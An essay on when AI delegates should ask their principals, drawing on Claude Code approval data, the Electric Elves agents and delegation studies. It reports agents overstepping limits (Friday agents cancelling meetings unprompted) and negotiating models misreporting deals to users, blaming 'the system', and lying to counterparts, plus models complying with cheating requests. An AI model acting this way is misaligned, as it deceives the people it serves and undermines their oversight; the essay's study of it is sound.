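A simple rule for escalation is that the delegate should ask when p × L is greater than c. Here p is the chance that the delegate is wrong, L is the loss that asking would prevent, and c is the cost of asking. If p is 0.1 and c is £1, the delegate should ask when the possible loss is more than £10. Asking saves £3 on average when the possible loss is £30, but only 20p when it is £2.

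The rule depends on a good estimate of p, and an overconfident delegate will ask too rarely. If it estimates p at 0.01 when the true value is 0.1, it will calculate the expected loss on £30 as £0.30 instead of £3 and carry on without asking. The café can partly correct for this by basing p on how often the delegate has been wrong before. It can also set an amount above which the delegate must always ask.

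Small losses can add up too. Suppose the delegate may have misunderstood something, and the mistake would cost the café £2 every morning. If p is 0.1, the expected loss for one morning is £0.20, which doesn't justify a £1 question. Over twenty mornings, the mistake would cost £40 and the expected loss is £4, so one question is worth asking. The delegate therefore has to apply the rule to the combined loss from all the deals the misunderstanding would affect.

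The rule also fails if the owner approves requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. In August 2026 the company reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its programming tool approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless.

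A test that deliberately included dangerous commands gives better evidence. Human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a software site that discusses Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the café's owner caught mistakes at the overall 13.6% rate, a question that costs £1 about a possible £30 loss would save only 41p on average.

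An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, which helps explain why Anthropic made automatic review the default. But screening for dangerous commands wouldn't reveal that the café is closed on Thursday. Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but approved nearly all individual steps. Plans and steps aren't equally likely to need changing, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when asked a few substantial questions. The café's delegate might do better to show the owner a weekly plan than to ask about each morning.

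### The Electric Elves

Researchers faced similar problems long before language models. Around 2000, a group at the University of Southern California gave each member a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch, tracked the user's location and volunteered the user to give talks. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe described the system, called the Electric Elves, in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Adjustable autonomy means that an agent varies how much it decides for itself and hands control to a person in key situations.

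Earlier researchers had proposed that an agent should hand over control when doing so had a higher expected benefit, when the agent was uncertain, or when a mistake could do serious harm. Those rules mostly dealt with one agent and one user, but in an office, other people are also waiting for the answer.

At first, Friday learned from examples what its user would want and when the user would want to decide. If it asked a question and got no reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday decided. This helped, but some of the results were dramatic:

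- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the five minutes ran out.
- Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The director's meeting shows the danger of a confident mistake, and the 50 postponements show how small disruptions add up. The time limit caused a different problem, because the decision went back to Friday when it expired, even when Friday was no better able to make it than five minutes earlier.

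Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of steps, such as asking a person, buying more time if nobody answers, and deciding for itself only if further delay would do too much harm. Suppose the parcel firm's £25 offer for Thursday expires at six, and the café's delegate thinks there is a 10% chance that the café will be closed. The café gains £5 from the deal if it is open and loses £25 if it is closed. Asking the owner costs £1, and there is a 50% chance of a reply by six. For 50p the firm will keep the offer open for another hour, which raises the chance of a reply to 90%.

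| What the delegate does | Average result for the café |
|---|---|
| Accepts without asking | £2.00 |
| Asks, and lets the offer expire if there is no reply | £1.25 |
| Asks, and accepts at six if there is no reply | £2.25 |
| Asks, buys an hour if necessary, then accepts if there is still no reply | £3.00 |

Accepting without asking is worth £2 on average (0.9 × £5 − 0.1 × £25). If the owner replies in time, they would refuse the deal if the café was closed, which raises the average to £4.50 before subtracting the £1 cost of asking. Buying the hour costs 25p on average, because half the time the owner has already replied and the hour isn't needed.

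The right fallback depends on the size of the possible mistake. If the wrong deal would cost £60, accepting without a reply would lose the café £1.50 on average, so the delegate should treat silence as a refusal. If the offer expired, the café would keep its present booking, whereas cancelling the director's meeting meant that Tambe had to explain the cancellation.

The revised system made many thousands of decisions over several months, and Scerri and colleagues judged them consistently sensible. Users still wanted firmer guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or reserve particular decisions for themselves, whatever the calculation recommended. The agents also let the group's human leader help choose who would present at research meetings, because the group could end up with the same speaker every week even if each agent acted responsibly. *Electric Elves* (Tambe,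 Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later retrospective, draws lessons about privacy and office social norms as well as about when an agent should ask.

### What happens when the principal joins in

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a delegate behaves better when its user is involved. The study ran 11,200 negotiations, using seven games and eight language models. In some, the delegate received its user's preferences in writing and bargained alone. In others, it had to learn them by talking to a simulated user, could consult that user during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. The other side's delegate always worked alone.

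| Simulated user | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct towards the other side | Runs with misconduct towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | | 2.6% | Not possible |
| Present but passive | −0.3% | About 4% | 8.6% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | About 4% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

Users who took part got better terms, and an opening conversation alone produced about half the gain. Their agents also bargained harder, made more offers and conceded in smaller steps. Most of the benefit came in games about a price or a sum of money. Taking part made no significant difference in two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods and could both gain by finding out what the other valued.

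The gain is hard to attribute to better information, because agents without a user already had the full preferences in their instructions. Some of it may have come from coaching, since GPT-5.6 Terra played the user and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, improved most, by 19%. But Terra's own payouts as an agent rose by 9.6%, so help from a stronger model can't be the whole explanation.

The misconduct included false claims of urgency and false reports of what had happened. In one run, the user kept saying "I'll leave it to you". The agent promised to make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". In another, a user described a price as a strong target, not a hard minimum, but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. Pan and colleagues counted that tactic separately and found it in 17% of runs with an active user and 3% of runs without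 one.

Some of these figures sound worse than they are. An agent can't mislead an absent user, so the 14.3% has no baseline. Half of Haiku's runs contained such misconduct, compared with 1.6% of Terra's, and without Haiku the average would be about 9%. The most common fault towards the other side was a false statement about the negotiation, which may often have been unintentional. Longer talks gave agents more chances to go wrong, although this explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards the other side. The users were themselves language models, so real people might have a different effect.

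Still, the study is good evidence that involving a person is not a safeguard in itself. The misconduct didn't improve the agents' results, so a user who looked only at the price would have no reason to suspect it. Users had to approve deals without seeing the agents' conversation, which their own agent misreported in about 13% of runs. Even a careful user can approve the wrong deal if the approval request is false, so the booking system or an arbiter should supply the terms that the user approves.

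### How delegating changes people

Using a delegate can also change what the principal asks for. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) studied this with two games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a prize, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the second game, the proposer keeps their share even if the other player refuses. Some participants played directly, and others told a computer agent in advance exactly what to do.

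People who instructed an agent offered an average of 7.2 of their 20 lottery tickets, compared with 6.4 for people who played directly. They were also less likely to accept an unfair offer of two or three tickets: 39% did, compared with 62% of direct players.

A further experiment suggests that people accepted fewer unfair offers because they planned in advance, not because they used an agent. People who had to list their answers to every possible offer beforehand, without an agent, accepted unfair offers 46% of the time, compared with 45% for people who used an agent and 60% for people who played directly. De Melo and colleagues think that considering every case in advance makes people rely more on general principles.

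De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) also found a similar effect with self-driving cars. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, they report that people programmed their cars to cooperate more than they would have at the wheel. The experiments had 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch said the team had expected the machines to make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also found more cooperation when people delegated, in a game where the whole group loses if its members contribute too little.

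Fairness of this kind can lead to fewer deals. In the 2018 study's last experiment, participants sold mobile phones to a buyer who made tough offers and barely improved them. Of those who used an agent, 23% reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly. A café owner who writes the mandate the night before might offer the parcel firm a fairer price, but might also instruct the delegate to reject an unfair offer that the owner would have grudgingly accepted in the morning. People also offered fewer tickets to an agent that represented someone than to a person, so the other side may be less generous to a café that sends a delegate.

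Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found a less flattering effect. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others delegated the reports to a machine:

| How people instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
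| Chose example data to train it on | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without telling it themselves or spelling it out. The dial result probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The drop to 75% is harder to explain this way, because those participants had to write down the false numbers they wanted.

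These findings are compatible with de Melo's, because sharing a prize fairly with another player is different from lying to an experimenter for a few cents, and de Melo's participants couldn't leave their agents to work out the unpleasant details. Both sets of results favour mandates that make clear to principals what they are asking for. The instruction "Get the best price you can" is similar to the profit dial. If a form instead asks "May your delegate claim to have another offer when it doesn't?", it is much harder for the principal to authorise lying without noticing.

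A human representative can also refuse. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, people acting as agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy was a specific ban on misreporting at the end of the principal's instructions, while general reminders about honesty worked less well.

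Principals may not choose delegates that refuse to lie. When people could pick an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Rules against lying therefore need to apply to every vendor, or the honest ones may lose customers. Mell, Lucas and Gratch add that dealing with an artificial agent can change which negotiating tactics people endorse, often dramatically, so principals may later change their answers about what conduct is acceptable.

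### When an accurate delegate isn't enough

A delegate that could predict its principal's choices almost perfectly would be good enough to book most delivery slots, because the café cares about when the milk comes and what it costs, not who made the booking. For some other decisions, it also matters who decides.

Consent to serious harm is the clearest case. A surgeon can't operate just because a patient's delegate is 99% sure the patient would agree, and the patient must be free to refuse at the last minute. People do authorise relatives to make medical decisions for them, but usually for times when they can't decide for themselves. Likewise, if the parcel firm at the bay offers to pay the café to store flammable goods beside its kitchen, the café's delegate can negotiate the price, but the owner and staff should decide whether to accept the danger. People can't approve every risk, since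 any delivery might cause a fatal accident, but they should decide on deals that create a serious new danger, particularly one that could cause harm no later review could undo.

People should also decide conflicts between rights. Suppose an early delivery would block the ramp that wheelchair users need to reach the clinic. The clinic's delegate might correctly report that the clinic would accept £40 for this, but the clinic would be selling its patients' access. Giving every patient a delegate wouldn't solve the problem, because a right to enter the building is meant to hold even against someone who can pay more. Delegates could still look for a time when no patients are due. If there isn't one, someone with the authority to do so should decide, explain the decision to the people who lose, and be accountable for it.

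The group's own rules are a third case, because they affect every later bargain. The parcel firm's delegate might offer the café £5 to vote against late requests, and the café's delegate might accept. Even if both delegates served their principals accurately, the clinic would lose its chance to get an early slot for its vaccines. Delegates also shouldn't vote on when they have to ask a person, since they could then bargain away the limits that their principals rely on. The Elves' users set such limits themselves. Rules change rarely, so meeting to vote on them would take the three businesses little time, and a mistake could last for years.

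Finally, people sometimes have no settled preference for a delegate to predict. If the three businesses and their neighbours discussed closing the bay on Saturdays and putting out tables, some of them would change their minds after hearing from a neighbour who can't sleep, or from a driver who would lose a shift. De Melo's experiments show that the way people make a decision can change it. A delegate that perfectly copied how people respond on the spot would accept unfair offers more often than one that perfectly copied the answers they plan beforehand. Making a delegate more accurate doesn't settle which of the two it should copy.

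A very good model might predict where the neighbours' discussion would end. That could help in preparing for a meeting, but it wouldn't replace one. Without the meeting, people who had never heard the arguments would be bound by a compromise they hadn't come to accept, and the driver would have had no chance to persuade them.

### People without time to decide

A serious objection to reserving decisions for people is that these decisions tend to go to those who have free evenings, speak confidently and understand the paperwork. The parcel firm can send a manager to every meeting, but the café's owner has to be up at five. For someone who is ill, or who struggles with the language, a delegate may be the only practical way to take part.

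The escalation rule has the same bias. If an interruption costs the parcel firm's manager £1, a delegate with a 10% chance of being wrong should ask before risking a loss of more than £10. If an interruption during breakfast costs the café's owner £5, a delegate with the same chance of being wrong should ask only when the possible loss is above £50. The rule saves each person's time, but the busier person ends up with more mistakes.

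Pan and colleagues' results also support the objection. Their active users gained against a side whose user was absent, and in a game about dividing $100, one side's gain comes from the other's share. If real people have the same effect, requiring them to stay involved in ordinary bargaining would help whoever has more time. Letting people do without a delegate wouldn't fully solve this either. In two of Köbis and colleagues' studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, and the researchers recommend always keeping that option. But the task was reporting a few die rolls, which takes much less time than haggling over a bay every evening.

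The objection seems right for routine deals, and the café should be able to leave the bargaining to its delegate after one good conversation about what it needs. The objection is weaker for the few decisions people should keep, because the group can make it easier to take part in them. It could hold one meeting every few months, pay people for their time, and let them vote over several days. Delegates could explain the proposals in plain language and pass on objections from people who can't attend. The resident who works nights could send a delegate to speak at the meeting, read the delegate's summary after work, and vote before going to bed.
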